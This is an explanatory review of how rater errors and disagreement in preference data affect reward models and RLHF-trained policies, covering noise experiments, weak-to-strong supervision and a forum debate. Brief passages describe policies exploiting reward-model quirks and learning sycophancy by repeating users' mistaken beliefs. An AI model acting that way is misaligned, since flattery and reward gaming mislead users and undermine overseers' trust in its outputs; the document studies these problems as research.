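If a person rates the same output twice and the ratings conflict, at least one rating doesn't reflect a stable view. Researchers can therefore detect unreliable ratings without knowing the correct rating.

In PRISM, a collection of chatbot replies that people scored from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply to the same prompt. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello". The researchers classified 57% of the cases as ratings with no real opinion behind them, and 32% as opinions formed on the spot, which change with what the rater happens to notice.

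They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. On pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100, the maximum, and a reworded version at 0.

Raters gave these scores on a long scale, where they can more easily be inconsistent than when choosing between two outputs. Mistakes like the greeting scores also look random, so they would largely average out.

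The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also rated prompts as more harmful, by a mean of 13 points, and this difference would not average out. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but they don't explain how that count relates to the 18.6%.

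The measure of inconsistency is questionable, so the result doesn't establish that careless raters make the labels too lenient. The measure divides the spread of a rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the spread for random selections of prompts that the same person rated. A careful rater who distinguishes mild from severe prompts within a theme will have a wide spread and so appear inconsistent, while a rater who gives every prompt on the theme 100 will appear perfectly consistent. The result shows that the choice of raters changes the labels in a particular direction, but not which labels are correct. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

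### Working conditions

Raters' working conditions might also affect their judgments. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide all day, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

In their model, if a fraction f of labels come from raters in such a state, and the state changes the chance of preferring the comforting reply by δ, the recorded preference shifts by f × δ. If 20% of labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. As with any systematic error, collecting more labels doesn't reduce the shift. Raters who work for the same company on the same material may also make correlated errors, which makes the shift harder to measure.

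These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in preference data. If it were as large as in the example, it would be about half the size of the strongest single-feature effect in the HH-RLHF data. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers screen disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their paper as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The most direct test would check whether raters favour validation more as they see more distressing content, but that needs records that only AI companies and their contractors have.

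### When raters want different things

The figures from the majority-of-three calculation would be the same if raters simply had different preferences and nobody was wrong, although every disagreement has so far been counted as an error. If 83% of people sincerely preferred one summary and 17% the other, two people would agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three would agree with a fourth person 78% of the time.

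Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply their reading consistently, so checking whether raters contradict themselves won't reveal the difference.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses what happens when a developer fits a single reward to such data. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, including their values, their knowledge and how they read the instructions. The fitted reward then ranks outputs by the Borda count, a voting rule that amounts to scoring each output by how often, on average, it beats the alternatives.

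Suppose that a question has a short, a medium and a long answer. Of the raters, 55% like brevity and rank them short, medium, long. The other 45% want detail and rank them medium, long, short. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 55% against medium, 55% against long | 55% |
| Medium | 45% against short, 100% against long | 72.5% |
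| Long | 45% against short, 0% against medium | 22.5% |

The reward model gives the medium answer the highest score, although most raters prefer the short one. That is a reasonable compromise here. But anyone who used the reward model to find mislabelled comparisons would count 55% of the comparisons between short and medium answers as errors, even though every rater reported their preference correctly.

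The outcome also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. Without the long answer, the short one would have scored highest. The average is therefore a poor guide to what people want when their values conflict, for example over how strictly a model should refuse risky requests.

The same averaging occurs if the hidden difference is that some raters share a misconception. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes fitting a range of possible scores for each output. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign of hidden conflict, but they cannot tell from it which raters are right.

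### How much of the disagreement is error

Most disagreement between raters about summaries probably comes from oversight rather than taste. Stiennon and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons with one another, compared with 65% to 80% without discussion. People can often settle a disagreement by pointing out a detail the other person missed, which wouldn't work if the disagreement were purely a matter of taste. Discussion can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague, so the 95% figure may overstate how much of the disagreement came from oversight.

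Taste and ambiguity matter more in open-ended conversation, where Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined to these causes. Safety labels also seem to include many borderline cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new human labels reversed the safe-or-harmful verdict on 27.5% of a set of prompts. Yet training a classifier on the new labels raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, only from 0.800 to 0.811. If most of the reversals had corrected clear mistakes, the improvement would probably have been bigger.

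The majority-of-three calculation gives an error rate of about one in six. Because some of the disagreement is legitimate, that is a reasonable upper estimate for scattered errors in these datasets. It does not cover errors that all raters share.

Error rates measured against an outside check depend heavily on what raters can see. In the experiments described earlier, the rate was 5% to 10% for Atari clips, but more than 40% when people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Most errors in easy comparisons are probably random. When raters can't check an answer, they have to go by whatever makes it seem right, and raters who rely on the same cues will tend to make the same mistakes.

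## How fast does performance fall as random errors increase?

Scattered errors may affect up to one comparison in six. To measure how much these errors reduce performance, researchers take labels that they treat as correct, corrupt a known share of them and train on the result.

### Noise rates and flip rates

The term "noise rate" means different things in different papers. Some experimenters reverse labels, while others replace them at random, and a random replacement is often correct by chance. If half the labels are replaced with coin tosses, only a quarter of all the labels end up wrong.

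| What happens to a share s of the labels | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| The experimenter reverses them | s |
| Coin tosses replace them | s/2 |
| Random draws from a seven-level scale replace them | equivalent to s/2 |
| They move one level up or down that scale | 0 |

The seven-level scale runs from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. A label drawn at random from this scale reverses the original preference three times in seven and produces a tie one time in seven. On average, random labels favour neither output, so they reduce the better output's advantage as much as coin tosses would. Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. "100% noise" can therefore mean a flip rate of 100%, 50% or zero, depending on the type of error.

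Experimenters also inject flips into labels that already contain rater mistakes. If 15% of labels were already wrong and the experimenter reverses 25% at random, the better output keeps (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) = 35% of its lead, as it would at a single flip rate of 32.5%. Flipping 25% of the labels quadruples the number of comparisons needed, whatever the original error rate.

### Simulated raters for robots

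*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested training algorithms with six simulated raters. Each rater compares two short clips of a robot using the true reward, and five of the six each depart from perfect choice in one way.

| Rater | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Error-free | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its choices at random |
| Uncertain | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
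| Short-sighted | Gives each moment 0.9 times the weight of the next one |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Tying | Calls a tie if the clips are nearly equal |

The short-sighted rater simulates people who remember mainly the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

The researchers trained two walking robots and two robot arms with PEBBLE and with an updated version of the algorithm by Christiano and colleagues. Both algorithms did fairly well with the error-free, skipping and tying raters, but often did poorly with the mistaken and uncertain ones. On the harder tasks, such as walking on four legs, ties and skipped questions were more useful than perfect choices. Forcing a rater to choose between two nearly equal clips may lead the reward model to treat a trivial difference as important.

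The small number of labels may explain why a flip rate of 10% did so much harm, even though the formula calls for only 1.6 times as many comparisons. The walking robots had at most 2,000 labels. An agent with 1,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, should learn about as much as one with 640 correct labels, and this can be a serious loss while the agent is still improving quickly. A network can also memorize wrong labels more easily when it has few labels. Lee and colleagues tried to prevent memorization by training towards 95% certainty in each label instead of 100%, but the gains were marginal.

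### Language models with up to half the labels wrong

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on language. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the gold reward. The policy, a 770-million-parameter model, learned either to summarize Reddit posts or to reply helpfully in a dialogue.

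For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight outputs from the base policy and grouped them at random into four pairs. A simulated rater labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained the policy on the labels with DPO. They then measured the win rate, the share of new prompts on which the trained policy's output had a higher gold reward than the base policy's. A win rate of 50% means that the trained policy did no better than the base policy.

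They used three kinds of simulated rater, each at flip rates from 5% to 50%:

- The first reversed labels at random.
- The second followed the Bradley–Terry model. At an overall flip rate of 20% on summaries, it was wrong about 42% of the time when the gold scores differed by 0.3, and 3% of the time when they differed by 3.
- The third added a normally distributed error to each output's gold score before comparing them, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

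The win rate fell faster at higher flip rates. Below a 30% flip rate, a 10-point increase in flips lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy at a 45% flip rate, and made it worse than the base policy only at 50%. The three kinds of rater did similar harm at the same flip rate.

The researchers warn in their abstract that a 10-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but this steep decline occurs only near the top of the range of noise levels. At one error in six, the upper estimate for scattered errors in human comparisons of summaries, the curve is still fairly flat. The researchers put the share of wrong labels in common preference data at 20–40%, which reaches the steeper part of the curve. However, they count every disagreement with a reference judgment as an error, including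 differences of taste.

### Why the decline speeds up

Randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the better output's lead by 1 − 2e, so each additional ten percentage points of flipped labels removes a fifth of the original lead. The win rate falls unevenly because a policy far better than the base policy can lose much of its advantage and still win almost every time.

For example, suppose the gold rewards of the base policy's outputs follow a normal distribution, and training on error-free labels raises their average by four standard deviations without changing the spread. Suppose also that when some labels are flipped, this gain shrinks in proportion to the remaining lead of correct labels over flipped ones.

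| Flip rate | Remaining lead | Error-free comparisons worth 1,000 noisy ones | Win rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 640 | 98.8% |
| 20% | 60% | 360 | 95.5% |
| 30% | 40% | 160 | 87.1% |
| 40% | 20% | 40 | 71.4% |
| 45% | 10% | 10 | 61.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |

The first ten percentage points of flips lower the win rate by one point, and the last ten lower it by 21. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the same pattern as the experiment. If the gain were only two standard deviations, the curve would be flatter, with the win rate falling 5 points over the first ten points of flips and 11 over the last ten.

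The third column shows a second reason for the steep fall. Raising the flip rate from 40% to 45% removes three quarters of the remaining information, so a policy trained on a fixed number of comparisons may run short of data.

Neither reason explains why the win rate dropped below 50% when the labels were pure noise. DPO still changes the policy in that case, but the changes are random, and most random changes to a working language model probably make its outputs worse.

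### Stronger penalties and cleaner data

Gao, Alon and Metzler tried to limit the damage with a stronger KL penalty, but it didn't help, and for summaries it sometimes lowered the win rate further. This makes sense because random errors already make the policy move too little, and a stronger penalty holds it back even more. Increasing dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful.

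Filtering worked better when the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, measured by σ(difference in gold reward). A threshold of 0.8, which requires the gold scores to differ by at least 1.39, removed more than half the pairs but improved the policy at every flip rate for the two raters who erred mostly on close pairs. It did not help with purely random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse for every rater.

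This filter used the gold reward, which no developer has, to decide which pairs were clear. The experiment therefore shows how much good filtering could achieve, but a developer would have to estimate the differences in quality and would sometimes get them wrong. When Stiennon and colleagues removed labels that their human raters were unsure about, the reward model got worse.

The win rate is also an imperfect measure of improvement because it depends on the gold reward model. That model was trained on human choices, so it probably rewards length or confidence if the raters shared a preference for them. It also supplied the correct labels and scored the results, so a policy that learned its quirks would count as improved.

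The researchers tested only DPO, but they expect other training methods to give similar results because those methods optimize essentially the same objective. In their experiment, DPO learned from a fixed set of outputs by the base policy. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model keeps producing new outputs and can find ones that the reward model scores too highly, so errors that did little harm in this experiment could do more harm with that method.

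### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

Several experiments from 2026 test only the reward model, measuring how often it scores the better of two outputs higher. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and the results for ordinary training show how the amount of data matters. They trained two small models, Gemma and Gemma 2, on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons and reversed 25% of the labels in some runs. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

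| Model and test | 40,000 labels | 40,000, with flips | 400,000 labels | 400,000, with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, held-out | 68.8% | 66.0% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2, held-out | 74.5% | 71.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| Gemma, RewardBench | 64.5% | 61.1% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2, RewardBench | 75.7% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

On RewardBench, the flipped labels lowered scores by 3.4 and 8.2 points with the smaller training set, but by only about one point with the larger one. On the held-out comparisons, more data hardly reduced the drop, which stayed between 2 and 3.3 points.

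These figures allow a rough check of the flip formula. Under the formula, 400,000 comparisons with 25% of labels flipped are worth 100,000 with none flipped, so accuracy should fall between the results for 40,000 and 400,000 unaltered labels. It did in three of the four rows, and in the other it equalled the result for 40,000. A developer with ten times as many labels can therefore tolerate a lot of random error, but the labelling costs ten times as much.

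*Beyond Binary Preferences* covers a wider range of noise. The researchers took about 8,700 comparisons labeled on the seven-level scale, replaced some of the labels with random draws, and trained a reward model on the result. RM-Bench is the same kind of test as RewardBench.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
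| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The decline speeds up here too. On both tests, the last step lowered the score by more than all the earlier steps combined. Moving every label by one level, which the researchers also call 100% corruption, left the RewardBench score at 84.6%, as expected at a flip rate of zero. Moving only 75% of the labels gave 80.8%, so differences of about four points may be due to chance.

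Larger data sets seem to follow the same rule. Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of them wrong. As the number of comparisons grew, results improved along the same curve as with error-free labels, though the fit was slightly looser. Their theory also predicts this curve for noisy labels, but only once there are more comparisons.

### Accuracy can hide a weaker reward

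A reward model can keep ranking outputs correctly while the differences between its scores shrink. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed up to half the labels in HH-RLHF and measured both accuracy and the average score gap between preferred and rejected outputs. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30%, but its score gap had halved at 16%. Gemma 2's gap halved at 33%.

According to the flip formula, the reward model's score gap between two responses halves when 25% of labels are flipped if the responses are nearly equal, and at a lower flip rate if one is clearly better. DeBERTa's result fits this, but Gemma 2 kept more of its score gap than the formula predicts. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more robust. Under a given KL penalty, smaller gaps move the policy less, even if the reward model's accuracy looks almost unchanged.

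Wrong labels also make other influences on the score, such as output length, more visible. In the same experiment, the correlation between an output's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 at a flip rate of 50%, although the two figures may come from different correlation measures. The labels contained no information at that point, but the reward model still tended to give longer outputs higher scores.

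The RM-Bench results fit this finding. In that test's hard pairs, the worse answer is longer and better formatted than the good one. The model that *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes as trained entirely on random labels got 37% of the hard pairs right and 54% of the easy ones. Random errors can therefore weaken the signal that would otherwise outweigh a preference for length, though they don't create that preference. If a policy then optimizes such a reward, raters' random mistakes could contribute to a systematic fault in its outputs. None of these experiments trained a policy to test this.

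### Flips that depend on length

The three raters in the experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler did similar harm, but none of them favoured a particular kind of output, so the result doesn't show that only the number of errors matters. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on the length of the outputs. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF with DPO and measured how often its implied scores favoured the better output.

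| Flip rate | Random flips | Length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Random flips hardly mattered at rates up to 20%, but length-dependent flips at a rate of 10% removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The figures don't fall steadily, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference of more than ten points between the two kinds of flips at 10% is too large to dismiss. A curve measured with random flips can therefore badly underestimate the harm from the same number of patterned errors.

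### Human labels that mostly contradict the reward

The flip formula implies that training on labels with a flip rate above 50% should teach the opposite of the intended behaviour. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found two sets of human labels that seem to exceed this rate. Both sets compare clips of a simulated robotic hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the task's programmed reward in 60% of comparisons in one set and 55% in the other.

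Even so, the researchers' method scored 70 and 89 on the two sets, and an older method scored 76 and 75. To test the effect of noise directly, they reversed simulated labels for a four-legged robot. Performance fell gradually until 20% of the labels were reversed, and all the methods they tested did much worse as the share approached 50%. They conclude that poor human labels are the main limit on their results with the pen.

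But if 60% of the labels were random flips, they should have trained the hand to do badly, not just less well than it would have with better labels. The raters may have been judging something other than the programmed reward, such as whether a movement looked likely to succeed later. A label can contradict the reward without being a mistake, as when raters gave credit for progress in Enduro that the game's score ignored.

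The policy may also have learned most of its skill from the recordings of the hand it trained on, rather than from the labels. For the pen tasks, the method included a term that encouraged the policy to imitate the recorded movements. A run with shuffled labels would show how much the human choices contributed. Without one, the scores are weak evidence that training can overcome a majority of wrong labels.

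## Does a capable model copy its supervisor's errors?

A language model may already be able to answer a question that its raters get wrong. Training on the raters' choices could then replace the right answer with theirs or leave it in place. Two sets of experiments are relevant, one with mislabelled images and one in which a small language model supervised a larger one. Both were cited as evidence in a dispute over Yudkowsky's argument that the best predictor of raters' answers also predicts their mistakes.

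### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on data in which random labels far outnumbered correct ones. Their main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 images with a random label. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest noise level, about 11 of every 101 images of a given digit had the correct label, and about 10 had each of the nine wrong labels. A small network designed for images, trained on this data, classified 91% of new digits correctly.

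Label noise did more harm on harder image collections. With ten random labels for every correct one, a large network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the researchers added five random labels for every correct one, and the network's top five guesses included the right category 70% of the time. Noise also harmed simple networks more than large ones. A perceptron, the simplest kind, reached only 40% accuracy on the noisiest digits.

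These ratios are less extreme than they sound, because the errors are split among several wrong labels. With ten possible labels, wrong labels can outnumber right ones by almost nine to one and the right label will still be the most common, provided the errors are spread evenly. When raters compare two outputs, there is only one wrong label, so the right one is the most common only if fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

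The noise also increased the amount of data needed. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. Counting the random labels too, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The correct label's lead over each wrong one shrank from 1/11 of the labels to 1/51. If the data needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, as it does for flipped comparisons, the total should grow by a factor of about 21, which is close to the observed 23.

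Rolnick and colleagues attribute the result to training averaging over many examples at once. Updates from random labels point in different directions and mostly cancel, while updates from correct labels point the same way. To test this, they replaced the random labels with a loss equal to the average effect of infinitely many of them, and accuracy did not fall as the noise level rose. The damage in the ordinary runs therefore came from having a limited sample of noisy labels.

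The researchers also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits. They fixed the ratio at twenty noisy labels per correct one, which gives the correct digit about 14% of the labels, and shifted more and more of the wrong labels onto one digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until that digit was nearly as common a label as the correct one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to about half. It made little difference whether the favoured digit was one that networks easily confuse with the correct one.

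### Why the most common label wins

Suppose that 60% of the images of a 1 are labeled "1" and the other 40% are labeled "7". A classifier that fits these data well gives each image of a 1 a 60% probability of being "1" and a 40% probability of being "7". But researchers usually count only the most probable label as the classifier's answer, so they score it as right about every 1 even though it has learned the error in the labels.

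| Images of a 1 labelled "7" | Accuracy on 1s, most probable label | Accuracy on 1s, label drawn at random from the learned probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% |

The MNIST experiment tested biased noise only up to the level in the third row, where the two labels are equally common. It therefore shows that a network can ignore a regular error that most labels contradict. It didn't test an error that most labels share, and the same reasoning predicts that a network trained on such labels would give the wrong answer almost every time.

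The chess models outplayed their sources for the same reason. A policy trained with a weak KL penalty also mostly follows the majority of its raters.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

The MNIST labels depended only on which digit an image showed, and the network had no prior knowledge of digits. A language model has prior knowledge from pretraining, and its raters' mistakes depend on the details of each question. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an OpenAI experiment closer to this situation, with a small model in place of the human raters.

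They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data. The supervisor then labelled the other half, making the mistakes one would expect of a small model. A much larger pretrained model, the student, learned from those labels. Finally, a second copy of the large model learned from correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. The researchers measured success by

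share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. The share is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as with correct labels. In one of their tests, AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, supervised a newer network whose ceiling was 74.9%. The student reached 64.2%, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42%.

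The main tests used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 collections of language questions with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size |
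| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, which is evidence that a model doesn't simply learn to reproduce its labels. But the result was worst on the task that matters most for RLHF, in which the student learned from a small model's guesses to predict which of two replies a human rater had preferred.

Careless mistakes by the human raters can't explain the poor result. Random flips in the test labels would move all three accuracies closer to 50%, shrinking their distances from it by the same factor, so the share of the gap recovered wouldn't change. Burns and colleagues list the difference between this result and the one on the language questions as an open problem. They also treat the human choices as correct, so a student that recovered the whole gap would still have learned any mistakes the raters shared.

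Students showed clear signs of copying their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language questions and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some of the errors. The researchers acknowledge that with unlimited data, plain training should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

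They reduced the copying by training the student partly on its own answers. The target for each question became

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer

with α rising to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of only 20%, while the student leans towards it. The target for the correct answer is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 80%. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the typical share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

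The method works only if the student's initial prediction is usually right. If the student favors the wrong answer and the supervisor assigns the correct one a probability of 80%, the target for the correct answer drops to 20%. RIME, the method that relabels suspicious comparisons, has the same weakness. The gain also seems to depend on model size. The research group EleutherAI found in *weak to strong* that the method made little difference when a half-billion-parameter supervisor trained an 8-billion-parameter student.

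For reward modelling, the researchers improved results by first training the student to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which ones raters had preferred. This recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the total recovered was between 30% and 40%.

A student that copies errors may still represent the right answer internally. Burns and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple classifier to the network's internal activity, using correct labels. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the original network and 78% after the network had trained on the supervisor's flawed labels, close to the 82% achieved by full training on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract, so a developer with some trusted labels could recover much of the accuracy that the student's own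 answers lacked.

### Errors that are easy to predict

An appendix to the same paper tests how the type of error affects the student. In the first test, both supervisor and student were simple classifiers that used one language model's internal activity on science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features in that activity. Because the student could use all of them, it could reproduce every mistake, and it did hardly better than its supervisor.

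The researchers then flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these were much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to a supervisor's labels. Training removed these random errors but kept the supervisor's patterned ones, so the student was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

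In a second test, the researchers kept the error rate fixed and varied which labels were wrong. They reversed labels on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the questions on which a well-trained model was most or least sure. The students' accuracy differed greatly depending on which labels were reversed. Students learned errors that depended on prompt length very quickly, but when errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

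In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's own. The student could then match every label by repeating the supervisor's verdict. On average it recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original prompts. Training partly on the student's own answers raised recovery to only about 5% with the added sentence, compared with around 80% without it.

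That setting is artificial, but RLHF can produce something similar. When a user states a mistaken belief and raters favour agreement, the prompt contains the wrong answer that raters will reward. A policy can learn to repeat the user's mistake without a model of human psychology, which may partly explain why sycophancy is so common.

### The dispute over what the results show

In 2024, users of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, argued about these experiments. The argument began with *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024), a fictional dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Simplicia finds it plausible that a model would learn to exploit regular errors in human ratings. But she points out that classifiers still learn to recognize MNIST digits from mostly random labels, and asks why biased ratings should cause a disaster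 instead of a small loss of performance. Doomimir is interrupted before he can present his evidence.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that rater error was not the obvious lethality Yudkowsky had described. He noted that the MNIST result held even when the noise favoured particular wrong digits, and that the student models of Burns and colleagues improved with size even though the supervisor stayed the same. He later clarified that he still expected labelling mistakes to cause some real problems.

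John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had been arguing Doomimir's side in the comments. He replied that in the MNIST experiment the correct label was always at least as common as any other. Yudkowsky is concerned about cases where people predictably choose the wrong answer, which the network would then learn. Wentworth thought the experiment was consistent with Yudkowsky's account but not very relevant either way.

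Turner answered that a network can't avoid learning the majority label, because its outputs have no meaning apart from the labels people attach to them. He also thought Yudkowsky's argument should predict that accuracy falls steadily as a regular error becomes more common, but accuracy had hardly fallen. Wentworth responded with the reasoning about the most probable label, which predicts that accuracy stays flat and then drops suddenly.

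Wentworth was right that the flat line follows from how the researchers scored the answers, so it is little evidence of whether the network had learned the error. Someone objected that accuracy on ImageNet fell long before any wrong label could have become more common than the right one. But another participant suggested that a shortage of data can explain that drop, and the test with infinitely many random labels supports this explanation.

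For his second argument, Wentworth estimated how many of the student's errors came from its supervisor. He read approximate figures for the language questions off the paper's graphs.

| | Share of questions | Student gives the supervisor's answer | Student is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 60% | 90% | 6% of all questions |
| Supervisor wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% of all questions |

On these figures, the student is wrong on 34% of questions and gives the same wrong answer as its supervisor on 28% of all questions. Wentworth concluded that copying the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

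The arithmetic is correct, because each question has only two answers and a student that agrees with a mistaken supervisor is also wrong. The inputs also look reasonable. They imply that the student is right 66% of the time. Burns and colleagues report an average of 82% for full training on correct labels in a subset of the tasks. If that is the ceiling, the student recovers 6 of the 22 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 27%. This is close to the 25% they found with the weakest supervisor and the largest student.

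Turner replied that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues had found this, even though larger students were better able to imitate the supervisor.

Another commenter then objected that the estimate counts all 28 points as copying, which assumes that the student would have answered all of those questions correctly if trained on perfect labels. But some questions are hard for any model, and two models with similar training will make some of the same mistakes even if neither learns from the other.

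The ceiling gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A model at the 82% ceiling gets 18% of questions wrong. If its mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's, about 7 of those 18 points would fall on questions that the supervisor also got wrong. If the same questions were hard for both models, all 18 would. Copying therefore accounts for between 10 and 21 of the 28 points. The student falls 16 points short of the ceiling, so Wentworth was probably right that copying was the main obstacle, though his figure for it was too high.

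The objection also weakens Turner's reply. A larger model would share fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes even if it were trained on perfect labels, because it makes fewer mistakes overall. The fraction of the gap recovered is a better guide because it compares each student with its own ceiling. This fraction rose with the student's size on the language questions, as it must if Turner is right, but it fell on the chess puzzles and stayed low on reward modelling.

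The same commenter considered the appendix on easily predicted errors the strongest reason to doubt that the main results would apply to human supervision. Burns and colleagues similarly worry that a small model's mistakes may have been unusually hard for their students to imitate, because the students had learned from human writing, not from the outputs of small models. Human mistakes should be easier to imitate, because pretraining data contains many examples of them. Human writing also contains the correct answers to many of the test questions, which may have helped the students do better than their supervisors.

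### When a student has to correct its teacher

According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang and colleagues, 2024), a student model improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors.

For example, suppose a teacher labels ten rewordings of the same question and gets three of them wrong. If the student treats all ten as the same question, it must give them all the same answer. The correct answer matches seven of the labels, so training favours it, and the student gets all ten right. If the teacher gets seven wrong, training favours the wrong answer. If the three wrong labels are all on the longest versions, a student that takes length into account can match every label, including the wrong ones.

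Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the size of the improvement to how badly the student fits its teacher. For predictions of a number, with errors measured by their squares, the result is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is the squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. Take two outputs that both deserve a score of 0.8. The teacher gives them 1.0 and 0.4, for a total squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. A student that cannot tell the two outputs apart must give both the same score, and 0.7 fits the teacher best. Its misfit is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and its own error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, exactly the difference. A student that can tell them apart will reproduce 1.0 and 0.4, with no misfit and no improvement.

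The inequality requires that the student be able to learn the correct scores, and that it be able to learn the average of any two scoring rules it can learn. Under those conditions, a developer can use the student's disagreement with its teacher to estimate the improvement, without any correct labels. If either condition fails, the disagreement may only reflect new errors by the student.

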